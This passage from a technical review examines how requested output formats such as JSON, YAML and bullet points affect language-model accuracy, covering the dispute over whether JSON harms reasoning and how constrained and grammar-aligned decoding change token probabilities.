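Mistral's variance of 353.80 corresponds to a standard deviation of 18.8 points. Again, much of this variance comes from answers that never followed the format. The averages for bullet points and separators combine eight results, and Mistral's FI was zero in five of them. But not every low score was a format failure. With bullet points on the key phrase task, all its answers followed the format, and it scored 23.2 with the direct prompt and zero with the step-by-step prompt.

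A low variance does not mean that a model handles formats well. Gemma has the lowest variance in the table because it did about equally badly with all four formats. On the document task with direct answers, none of its outputs followed any of the formats.

Some of Gemma's failures came from misinterpreting the request. When asked to mark each document 1 or 0 and return the marks as a Python list, it sometimes wrote a program instead. In one case it replied with rules for a programming exercise, including a ban on certain software packages. When asked for bullet points on the same task, it returned numbers in square brackets.

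For mappings, all four models had higher estimated scores with JSON than with YAML. The gap was about 16 points for Gemma and Mistral, 7 for Llama and 4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mistral followed the JSON request 82.8% of the time and the YAML request 5.1% of the time. A typical error was to create the fields "Task_1", "Task_2" and "Task_3" where the prompt asked for one "Task" field containing a list. Llama followed the YAML request 72.0% of the time and the JSON request 45.7% of the time, yet its estimated score was higher with JSON.

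### Is familiarity the cause?

Long and colleagues attribute these differences to "format token bias". Some format markers appear more often than others in training data, so a model learns to assign them different probabilities. When a prompt asks for a format that was rare in training, the model is less likely to produce the right markers, and its answer may also be worse. This would explain why JSON did better than YAML, and why Python lists did well in models trained on a lot of code.

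The idea is plausible, but Long and colleagues did not test it directly. They did not count how often each format appears in the training data or measure the probabilities of the format markers. They describe bullet points as much less common than code-related formats but give no figures, and bulleted lists are not rare in ordinary documents. They attribute Gemma's programs to its having seen too much code. If familiarity with Python can both help and hurt, the hypothesis does not clearly predict which formats will do best.

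The paper's strongest evidence comes from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). After training on examples of all seven wrapping formats, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about equally well with each. However, the paper did not compare it with a model trained on the same questions in one format, so the improvement could have come from extra practice with the questions.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared four answer formats in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each, and counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two wordings right. Before multi-format training, GLM4-9B, an open-weight model, solved 76.7% of questions in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four.

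Liu and colleagues trained the model with 30% of the questions in all four formats and the rest as multiple choice. The share of questions solved in all four formats rose to 17.0% when the 30% were chosen at random, and to 17.8% when they were the questions on which the model had been least consistent. The same amount of training with multiple-choice questions alone left the share at 12.1%, although it raised multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2%. Practice with different formats therefore seems to matter, in addition to the amount of training.

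This supports the view that training can reduce sensitivity to format, but it does not show that uneven training caused the sensitivity. The experiment also changed the form of the question, which is a larger change than swapping bold for italics. Even when every training question appeared in all four formats, the model solved only 19.6% of questions in all four. On a separate benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, the same training improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the type of question.

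*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) presents evidence from inside five open-weight models that suggests where an answer format could have its effect. The models judged texts either with a rating from 1 to 5 or with a label such as yes or no. In one case, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

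Feldhus and colleagues traced which internal components affected each kind of answer. Of the 17 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) they analysed in Gemma 3 12B for one task, three contributed to both ratings and labels, nine only to ratings and five only to labels. They conclude that shared components form a judgement and separate, less reliable ones convert it into the requested format. This is consistent with the idea that a model can form an answer internally but fail to return it in some formats. The findings do not establish whether the conversion is unreliable because the format was rare in training.

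Task difficulty may also matter. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that asking for JSON made little difference on easy maths problems, but on hard ones it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 62.3% to 34.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on the hard problems with or without JSON. GPT-4o mini was equally familiar with JSON in both cases, so familiarity alone cannot explain why the format hurt its accuracy only on the hard problems.

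### Examples, repeated instructions and fine-tuning

Long and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using MMLU, direct answers and the seven wrapping formats. They added one or five solved examples in the required format, repeated the format instruction three times, or fine-tuned the model. The table shows averages over the seven formats, with the means and some of the variances recalculated from the paper's detailed results:

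| Change | FI | SysE | Estimated true score | Variance of SysE | Variance of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.99% | 43.5% | 59.8% | 235.33 | 61.1 |
| One example | 79.19% | 45.8% | 57.9% | 172.69 | 43.8 |
| Five examples | 85.31% | 45.5% | 53.2% | 111.78 | 32.9 |
| Instruction repeated | 68.46% | 42.4% | 58.3% | 377.66 | 146.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.58% | 73.5% | 73.8% | 0.71 | 0.93 |

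The paper's best-known result is that fine-tuning reduced the variance of SysE, which also counts failures to follow the format, from 235.33 to 0.71. The paper, however, defines format bias as the variance of the estimated true score, which fell from 61.1 to 0.93.

Examples made the model follow the format more often and brought the estimated scores closer together, but they did not clearly make it more accurate. With five examples, SysE, the share of answers both correct and in the right format, rose by only about two points, while the estimated true score fell by more than six. Perhaps the examples distracted the model, or perhaps the original estimate was too high because the answers that followed the format were correct more often than the rest. That kind of error shrinks as more answers follow the format.

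Long and colleagues also tested Gemma 2B, a smaller model. Without examples, it never followed the requests for square brackets, parentheses or triple quotation marks. One example raised its FI to 84.4% for square brackets and 80.1% for triple quotation marks, but lowered it from 98.9% to 23.0% for the placeholder. A developer who adds an example to a small model's prompt would therefore need to check that it does not disrupt a format the model already follows.

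Repeating the format instruction helped GPT-3.5 Turbo with most formats. For double parentheses, FI rose from 49.4% to 81.0%, but for the placeholder format it fell from 96.4% to 9.4%. The placeholder instruction asked the model to complete the sentence "So the answer is:", so three copies of it left several places where the answer might go. Long and colleagues found that the model had trouble identifying which one to fill.

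They still count repetition as a remedy, reporting that it reduced the variance. They seem to have compared the variance of SysE without repetition (235.33) with the variance of the estimated true score with repetition (146.8). Repetition increased the variance of both measures. Without the placeholder, repetition does reduce the variance of the estimated true score, from about 63 to 19. Repeating an instruction therefore seems useful for formats that stay clear when repeated, though it did not help Gemma 2B with any of the three formats it did not follow.

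Repeating the whole prompt, including the question, may be safer. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried this with seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly reduced it in none. The multiple-choice prompt also contained a sentence with a gap for the answer, much like the placeholder, but repeating it did not cause a similar collapse. Leviathan and colleagues attribute the gains to the second copy, whose tokens can draw on the whole prompt, whereas tokens in a single copy can draw only on those before them. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. They did not measure whether repetition reduced the differences between answer formats.

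Long and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,500 examples from MMLU's extra training questions, with more examples for the formats with the lowest SysE. Answer tags, bold and the placeholder had 500 each, while parentheses and quotation marks had 1,500 each. The training cost $63.86. Afterwards, the estimated true score was between 71.5% and 74.7% for every format.

The average estimate also rose by 14 points, which suggests that the model learned something about answering these questions as well as formatting the answers. Long and colleagues tested the model on the same benchmark and seven formats they had trained it on, so the experiment does not show that it would handle a new format better. The training may still be enough for a developer who always needs the same few formats.

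### Evidence from newer models

Newer models follow format requests much more reliably. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images and found that most closed models returned the required JSON every time. Almost all open models with more than 2 billion parameters did so more than 95% of the time. One exception was LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, which did so 69.3% of the time. In a test of long calculations, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found more format failures in smaller models, but hardly any once thinking was turned on.

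When nearly every answer follows the format, the estimated true score and the actual one are almost the same, and much of the variation that Long and colleagues measured disappears. Answers can still differ in content. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that format requests still lowered the performance of open-weight models but had little or no effect on most recent closed ones. The format can also change which model looks better. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three small models using fixed options, rating scales and open answers, and their ranking often reversed between formats.

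For the strongest models, the choice of format may now affect the number of attempts needed to produce valid output more than it affects accuracy. *LitXBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting experiments from scientific papers, compared answers written as JSON with answers written as code. For six recent models, F1 differed by no more than 0.04 between the two, but every model needed more attempts to produce valid output in JSON. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 2.0 attempts with JSON and 1.5 with code.

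## The dispute over whether JSON harms reasoning

A model that has to return JSON may also get more answers wrong. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format restrictions significantly reduced reasoning ability, and that stricter restrictions generally did more harm. In November 2024, Will Kurt of .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation, replied that bad prompts had caused the losses and that enforcing a structure improves accuracy. Later tests support parts of both positions. Many of the largest losses came from JSON that would not parse or from answers placed before the reasoning, but some losses remain even when neither problem occurs.

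### Four levels of restriction

Tam and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The three reasoning tasks were the GSM8K maths problems, Last Letter and Shuffled Objects. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of the names in a list, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes "NRDN". In Shuffled Objects, it works out the final arrangement after a series of swaps. The other four were classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases (DDXPlus).

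They compared four ways of getting an answer, from the loosest to the strictest:

- Free-form answers, in which the model reasons and answers in ordinary text.
- Two-pass generation, in which the model answers in free form and then converts that answer to the required format.
- A format request, which asks for JSON, XML or YAML and gives a schema.
- JSON mode, the provider setting meant to return JSON. For OpenAI's models, Tam and colleagues used function calling, in which the model fills in the arguments of a software function.

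The schemas had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Since small changes in wording can affect scores, Tam and colleagues combined three descriptions of each task with three wordings of the format and averaged the results over the nine prompts.

They used another model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract answers from free-form responses. They chose it because it agreed with GPT-4 Turbo more closely than the other cheap models did. GPT-4 Turbo had agreed with human readers on 293 of 300 answers.

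### The losses on GSM8K

In the paper's most striking result, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.99% on GSM8K when the prompt only asked for JSON, but 23.44% when the prompt also gave a schema. The table shows the results for four models, and its last column gives the reported gain from a second call that repaired broken outputs.

| Model | Free-form | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema | Failed to parse, with schema | With schema, after repair |
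|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% | 68.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% | 63.4% |

Claude's score fell mostly because of formatting failures. Tam and colleagues report that repairing the syntax raised it by 44.8 points, which suggests that about three-quarters of the broken outputs contained the right answer. The outputs that parsed were right only about 59% of the time. An estimate based on those alone, like the one Long and colleagues used for their fifteen formats, would therefore have been too low.

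With a schema, Claude's score also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The standard deviation across the nine prompts was 22.9 points, compared with 0.2 points without a schema.

Parsing errors cannot explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo lost about 27 points, since nearly all its outputs parsed. They also cannot explain why Llama's accuracy on Last Letter fell from 70.1% in free form to 28.0% in JSON, since only 0.15% of outputs failed to parse. Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the differences between formats, which seems right for these two cases but not for Claude on GSM8K.

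Leaving out the schema avoided most of the loss, but it would not suit many programs. Without a schema, the model may vary the field names, so the software cannot reliably find the answer.

### Stricter formats were not always worse

Over the five models and three reasoning tasks, requesting JSON with a schema lowered the score in ten cases and raised it in five. Gemini improved from 65.4% to 77.0% on Last Letter, and Claude from 36.6% to 49.3% on Shuffled Objects. The results for JSON mode were also mixed:

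| Task | Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Last Letter | Llama 3 8B | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1% | 55.5% | 51.9% |
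| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |
| DDXPlus | Llama 3 8B | 12.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |

(The paper gives slightly different free-form scores for GSM8K in two places.)

Llama did better on GSM8K in JSON mode than when the prompt only asked for JSON, probably because JSON mode prevented many of the parsing failures. On the diagnosis task, all three models did better with either kind of JSON than in free form. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps with classification by limiting the possible answers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also improved when only asked for JSON, which does not block any answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama did slightly better with the request alone than in JSON mode.

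A later version of the paper added GPT-4o mini and OpenAI's stricter feature, which enforces a developer's schema:

| Task | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last Letter | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The strictest setting scored higher than both the request and JSON mode on all three tasks, which does not fit the claim that stricter formats do more harm. It scored within three points of free-form answers, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of the free-form scores across prompts.

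### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Tam and colleagues found that one of the worst results, GPT-3.5 Turbo's on Last Letter in JSON mode, occurred because every response put the "answer" field before the "reason" field.

Their own example of a maths problem shows why this matters. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. She works 45 hours. With the reasoning first, a model can proceed like this:

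1. It generates 40 × 10 = 400 for the regular hours.
2. It generates 5 × 12 = 60 for the overtime.
3. It generates 400 + 60 = 460, using the two results already in the text.
4. It copies 460 into the answer field.

If the answer field comes first, the model has to generate the number before it has written any reasoning steps. It can still write the steps afterwards, but they cannot change the number. If the number is wrong, the model may generate steps that fit it, which may be worse than no explanation.

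GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1.8% on Last Letter is therefore weak evidence that JSON harms reasoning, because the test in effect compared answering directly with reasoning first. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect without JSON. When Qwen2.5 7B answered GSM8K problems in plain text, asking for the answer before the reasoning cut its accuracy by 67% relative to the usual order, to about 23%.

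On the same test, the accuracy of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, fell by only about 4%. LLaDA starts with a full sequence of blanks and fills them in over many steps, so it can settle the reasoning before an answer that appears earlier in the text. Accuracy fell by 46% for Dream, a diffusion model built from the weights of an ordinary left-to-right model. Training therefore seems to matter as well as the method of generation.

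The software engineer Dylan Castillo tested the effect of field order on GPT-4o in *Don't Put the Cart Before the Horse* (2024). He gave the model reasoning questions from the LiveBench benchmark in JSON mode, with the same two fields in either order. It scored 46.7% (95% CI 35.3% to 58.0%) with the reasoning first and 33.3% (95% CI 22.7% to 44.7%) with the answer first. The confidence intervals overlap, but both conditions used the same questions, and the difference was significant in a paired test.

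Putting a reasoning field first does not guarantee useful reasoning. When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the question about Eliza in JSON, it put the reasoning first but only described how to work out her regular pay and overtime pay and add them. It calculated neither amount, then answered 490. In free form, it had worked out each step and reached 460. This one example does not show how often the problem occurred, but the problem could explain losses in outputs that parsed and had the right field order.

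Function calling can remove the reasoning altogether. *Capacity, Not Format* found that GPT-4o mini scored 60% on hard maths problems in free form, 51% in JSON mode and 10% when it had to call a function. When calling a function, it usually produced only the arguments, with no text beforehand. The nine-point loss in JSON mode was not statistically significant.

### Gemini's alphabetical fields

Castillo (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Gemini's Structured Outputs*, found the same fault in Gemini 1.5 Flash, but there Google's software caused it. Castillo repeated the three reasoning tasks with a schema that put "reasoning" before "answer". When the software enforced the schema, scores fell by more than ten points on every task, because it sorted the fields alphabetically and so always put "answer" first. Castillo identified the sorting by testing 100 random schemas.

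Castillo renamed the "answer" field "solution", which comes after "reasoning" in the alphabet. This table compares the results without solved examples in the prompt with those of Tam and colleagues:

| Task | Test | Free-form | Schema in prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Tam and colleagues | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| GSM8K | Castillo | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Last Letter | Tam and colleagues | 65.5% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
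| Last Letter | Castillo | 82.7% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| Shuffled Objects | Tam and colleagues | 58.2% | 65.1% | not reported |
| Shuffled Objects | Castillo | 97.2% | 92.3% | 86.2% |

The new order cannot explain the whole difference between the two sets of results, because Castillo also rewrote the prompts and the free-form scores rose too, by 39 points on Shuffled Objects. But the near-zero score on Last Letter and the large loss on GSM8K disappeared.

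On Shuffled Objects, enforcing the schema still lowered the score by 11 points compared with free-form answers, and by 8 points with three solved examples in the prompt. Castillo concluded that Gemini handled JSON well when the schema was in the prompt but did worse when the software enforced it. Google later released software that seems to have fixed the sorting problem.

### How much the extractor contributes

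In *Say What You Mean* (2024), Kurt raised a different problem, the choice of answer extractor. Kurt took answers to Last Letter that Llama 3 8B had already generated for Tam and colleagues, and scored the same text in three ways:

| Extractor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One strict text pattern | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 |
| Several looser text patterns | 0.61 |

The strict pattern accepted only the words "answer is" followed by four letters. It missed "e-S-S-E", "AAA R" and "reye" in quotation marks, which a person would read as ESSE, AAAR and REYE. Kurt wrote the looser patterns after looking at these misses, so they might work less well on other outputs. Still, a text pattern is unlikely to find the correct four letters by chance, so 0.61 is probably closer to the model's true accuracy than 0.57.

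Tam and colleagues had themselves shown that the method of extracting answers can greatly change measured accuracy. On GSM8K, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 25.8% when a strict pattern extracted its answers and 69.3% when Claude 3 Haiku did. Llama 3 8B scored 46.9% and 55.7% respectively, so the choice of extractor reversed the ranking of the two models. A pattern that expects a digit straight after "The final answer is" would reject a correct answer written as "$460".

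The main GSM8K figure for Claude compares leniently scored text with strictly scored JSON. A capable model read the free-form answers and accepted small departures from the requested wording. A JSON output with a syntax error seems to have counted as wrong unless Tam and colleagues repaired it, which is why repair added so many points to Claude's score. That difference matters to a developer whose software has no repair step, but it does not measure reasoning.

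### Kurt's prompts and reruns

Kurt also objected that the prompts for free-form answers and for JSON mode were not equivalent. One free-form prompt for Last Letter told the model to think step by step and showed how to lay out the reasoning and the answer. A JSON-mode prompt for Llama told the model to "use the tool" but named no tool, did not mention JSON and gave no schema. Kurt argued that a model could not infer from this what to return. This is a strong objection to Llama's JSON-mode score of 7.6% on Last Letter. It does not apply to the ordinary format requests, which gave the field names, and Llama scored only 28.0% with those.

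Kurt then ran Llama 3 8B on the three reasoning tasks again:

| Task | Not enforced | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Last Letter | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Shuffled Objects | 0.41 | 0.44 |

In the Last Letter row, Kurt used a prompt that asked for JSON both with and without enforcement. The four-point gain therefore measures the effect of enforcing the structure, not the difference between free-form answers and JSON. With a free-form prompt, accuracy was 0.66 without enforcement and 0.68 when Kurt enforced a text pattern for the reasoning and answer.

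The JSON prompt was also much better than the original. It stated the schema, used the chat layout the model was trained on, and included a solved JSON example with four names, like the test questions, whereas the original example had only two. The enforced schema limited the reasoning to 250 characters and the answer to four capital letters, which ruled out answers of the wrong length. These choices are sensible for an application, but the gain may come from them rather than from enforcing JSON.

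The gains are also small. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so four points is about six questions, which could easily be chance. At least five of the reference answers were wrong, which could shift a score by up to 3.3 points. The task is to give the last letter of every word, but the reference answer for "Claudia Cole Matthew Juan Pablo" had four letters instead of five.

Tam and colleagues replied on the discussion page for *Let Me Speak Freely?* that Kurt had chosen a weak free-form baseline. Kurt's analysis started from a prompt that included one solved example, and Llama had scored 57.33% with it. Llama scored 78.00% on the same prompt without the example, one point above Kurt's best JSON result. Over all nine prompts, the average was 70.07% without an example and 44.64% with one. The example, which used two names, may have misled the model about the task.

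Llama did about equally well on Last Letter in free form and in JSON when each had a good prompt. This contradicts Kurt's claim that structure improves performance, at least for this task. It also suggests that the 42-point loss in the original experiment came largely from prompting. However, Kurt tested only one small model, so the reruns cannot show how the other models would perform.

### What "no causal effect" means

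Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with more comparable prompts, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks and found no causal effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios, though this result is weaker than it sounds.

Researchers at American Express gave GPT-4o each question in free form, JSON, XML and YAML. Every version asked for the reasoning and then the answer, in nearly the same words. They also varied the instruction by telling the model to approach the problem as a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist. Because they set the format themselves and kept everything else the same, they could attribute a reliable difference in accuracy to it.

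The paper used McNemar's test to decide whether a difference was reliable. The test counts only the questions that the model got right in one format and wrong in the other. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, GPT-4o gets 10 right only in free form and 4 right only in JSON, so JSON lowers accuracy by three points. If the format made no difference, each of those 14 questions would be equally likely to be right only in free form or only in JSON, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time. Because 18% is above the usual 5% threshold, this result would count as no causal effect.

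Yuan and colleagues ran this test for each instruction and combined the results. They then used the same procedure to test whether the instruction affected accuracy, and classified each case by whether the format, the instruction, both or neither had an effect, possibilities the paper shows as causal diagrams. The first test is the relevant one for whether JSON hurts accuracy.

The 48 scenarios are not 48 experiments. They come from eight tasks and three formats, which makes 24 comparisons, each judged at both a 5% and a 10% threshold. The five scenarios with an effect come from three comparisons:

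| Task | Format | Free-form | Structured | Effect at 5% | Effect at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled Objects | JSON | 99.2% | 96.5% | yes | yes |
| Last Letter | YAML | 94.0% | 97.7% | yes | yes |
| Detecting compilation errors | YAML | 83.1% | 79.1% | no | yes |

One of the three is an improvement. With 24 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result at the 5% threshold and two or three at the 10% threshold, so these results are only weak evidence of any effect.

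The format may still have made a difference on some tasks where no effect was reported. On a task about running computer networks, which had only 40 questions, GPT-4o scored 25% in free form and 33% in JSON, yet this counted as no effect. Two tasks with 1,782 items each give much better evidence, and their JSON scores were within about a point of the free-form scores. On GSM8K and Last Letter, GPT-4o scored at least 94% in every format, which left little room for a gain and may mean that the questions were too easy to reveal a loss.

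Other models showed clear losses. On Shuffled Objects, GPT-4.1 fell from 98.5% in free form to 85.9% in JSON, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 100% in JSON. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 84.1% to 60.3%, counting only questions for which it produced valid JSON under every instruction. Phi-3.5-mini lost 17 points when broken outputs counted as wrong, but a statistically insignificant 3 points when Yuan and colleagues excluded the questions with broken outputs.

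### A fairer comparison

The dispute mixed together several questions that need separate tests. Tam and colleagues showed that adding a schema to a prompt could badly lower the scores of models then in use, but they did not show that JSON syntax was the cause. Kurt showed that some of the JSON-mode results came from inadequate prompts and that enforcing a structure need not hurt a small model. The evidence that structure improves reasoning is much weaker.

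A fair test would give the model the same information in both the JSON and free-text conditions, ask for the reasoning before the answer in each, and allow enough tokens to finish. It would extract answers from both formats equally leniently and report parsing failures separately. It would also use several prompts, chosen before seeing the results, so that differences in prompt quality don't skew the comparison. The questions would have to be hard enough for any loss of accuracy to show.

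*Capacity, Not Format* comes close to this design. Its author, Hengxin Fan, noticed that a prompt for JSON is usually longer and asks for more than a prompt for free-form reasoning. Fan's JSON prompt asked for the known values, the approach, and a check of each step, so Fan wrote a detailed free-form prompt that asked for the same things. The extractor looked for the answer field in the JSON and, if that failed, took the last number in the reply. These are the results on hard maths problems:

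| Model | Short free-form prompt | Detailed free-form prompt | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

JSON lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 28 points relative to the short prompt and about 19 relative to the detailed prompt, because the detailed prompt's extra instructions lowered accuracy even without JSON. Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens before it finished. GPT-4o mini's 28-point loss remained when it had four times as many tokens and finished every answer, so the token limit cannot explain it.

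Requiring JSON can lower even stronger models' accuracy on harder questions. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it had to answer in JSON. The difference is seven problems out of 133, too few to estimate the effect precisely.

Even Fan's comparison does not show whether a loss comes from the request for JSON or from the software that enforces it. Experiments in 2026 separated these two causes but reached conflicting results. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the request, while *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes most of it to enforcement.

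## Constrained decoding and the probabilities it changes

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of an answer by changing the probabilities of its tokens, which can also affect the content. It may return a valid answer that the model would almost never have given without the constraint. Some researchers have tried to correct the probabilities, while others let the model reason before the constraint begins. A more basic problem is that much of the available software cannot enforce many of the schemas developers use.

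### From a schema to blocked tokens

The software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building every valid output. For the invoice schema, the rules might look like this:

```
record   → {"total": number, "due_date": due_date, "items": [items]}
due_date → text | null
items    → nothing | list
list     → text | text, list
```

The vertical bar means "or". The rule for a list refers to itself, so a list can have any length. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) converts schemas in much the same way. It turns fixed fields into a chain of rules, a list into a rule that repeats itself, and a choice between types into a set of alternatives.

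A finite automaton is enough for simpler formats. It is a set of states joined by arrows, each labeled with a character that may come next. If the only valid answers are "yes" and "no", the automaton starts in a state that allows "y" or "n", and after "y" it allows only "e". Formats with brackets nested to any depth need a parser that also tracks which brackets are still open.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how the parser takes the text generated so far and returns what may come next. One difficulty is that a model's tokens do not match the symbols in the grammar. A single token may contain a closing quotation mark and a colon, or half a field name. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) therefore compares the model's vocabulary with the grammar in advance, so the software can find the valid tokens quickly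 at each step.

The software then sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and picks from the rest (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *JSONSchemaBench*).

Enforcing a grammar can save time. Where the grammar allows only one continuation, such as a field name, the software can add it without running the model. On a set of function-calling schemas, the Guidance engine took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 without any constraint. Llama.cpp and Outlines took about 30.

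Setting some probabilities to zero means that the others no longer add up to one, so the software rescales them. If p is the model's probability for a token and q is the probability after the constraint, then:

```
q(token) = p(token) ÷ α    if the grammar allows the token
q(token) = 0               if the grammar blocks it

α = the sum of p over all allowed tokens
```

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call α, the total probability of the allowed tokens, the feasible mass in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. Suppose that, after the field name "due_date", the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to an opening quotation mark, 0.1 to null, and 0.6 to tokens that would break the format. Then α is 0.4, and constrained decoding raises the probabilities of the two allowed tokens to 0.75 and 0.25. The quotation mark is still three times as likely as null, so the constraint has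 not changed their relative probability at this step.

### How blocking can favour the wrong answer

Over several steps, the same procedure can heavily favour one answer. Suppose a program accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model starts its answer with "no" with probability 0.9 and "yes" with probability 0.1. After "no", the model usually continues to "no information" and stops with a probability of only 0.01. After "yes", it stops with a probability of 0.8.

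| Answer | Probability of first token | Probability of stopping there | Probability of whole answer | Share of valid answers | Share with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 10% | 90% |
| yes | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 90% | 10% |

Both first tokens are allowed, so the constraint changes nothing at the first step, and "no" comes out 90% of the time. After "no", the constraint blocks "information" and everything else except the end of the answer, whose probability rises from 0.01 to 1. The program then receives "no", although without the constraint "yes" was almost nine times as likely as "no" to be the model's complete answer. With greedy decoding, the result would be "no" every time.

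In Reddy and colleagues' formula, constrained decoding divides the original probability of a valid answer by the product of the α values from each step. Here α is 1 at the first step for both answers, but at the second step it is 0.01 for "no" and 0.8 for "yes". Blocking therefore multiplies the probability of "no" by 100 and that of "yes" by only 1.25.

The bias comes from the difference between these two factors. If every valid answer must start with an opening brace, forcing that brace divides all their probabilities by the same number, however unlikely the brace was. A developer could avoid the problem in this example by adding "no information" to the permitted answers, but in a long record it may be hard to see where a constraint has excluded what the model was likely to write.

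### Sampling valid answers in the right proportions

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this distortion in practice in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they constrained decoding with a grammar that accepted only 00000 or a five-digit string starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The first digit was about equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 the only valid string was 00000.

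Grammar-aligned decoding is their name for the task of avoiding this. The output must always be valid, and each valid answer should appear in proportion to the model's own probability for it. If P is the model's probability for a whole answer, the target Q is:

```
Q(answer) = P(answer) ÷ (sum of P over all valid answers)    if the answer is valid
Q(answer) = 0                                                if it is not
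```

Rejection sampling reaches this target exactly. The software lets the model answer freely and discards invalid answers until it gets a valid one. In the yes-or-no example, only 8.9% of free answers are valid, so this would take about 11 attempts on average. A long record under a strict grammar could take far too many attempts.

The alternative is to multiply each token's probability during generation by the chance that the model, continuing freely from that token, would end with a valid output. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. It is 0.01 after "no" and 0.8 after "yes", so the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which are in the correct proportions. Ordinary constrained decoding in effect treats this chance as 1 whenever any valid ending exists.

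Calculating this chance exactly is infeasible for most grammars because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. A language model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so the software would have to run the model on every continuation. If a token's probability depended only on the current grammar rule, the software could calculate the total for each rule once and reuse it.

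Park and colleagues therefore estimate it from earlier samples, with a method called ASAp:

1. Assume that every allowed token has a 100% chance of leading to a valid output, and sample an answer with ordinary constrained decoding.
2. At each position in that answer, record how much probability the model gave to blocked tokens.
3. Working back from the end, lower the estimated chance for each part of the answer by the probability lost.
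4. Sample again with the new estimates, and repeat.

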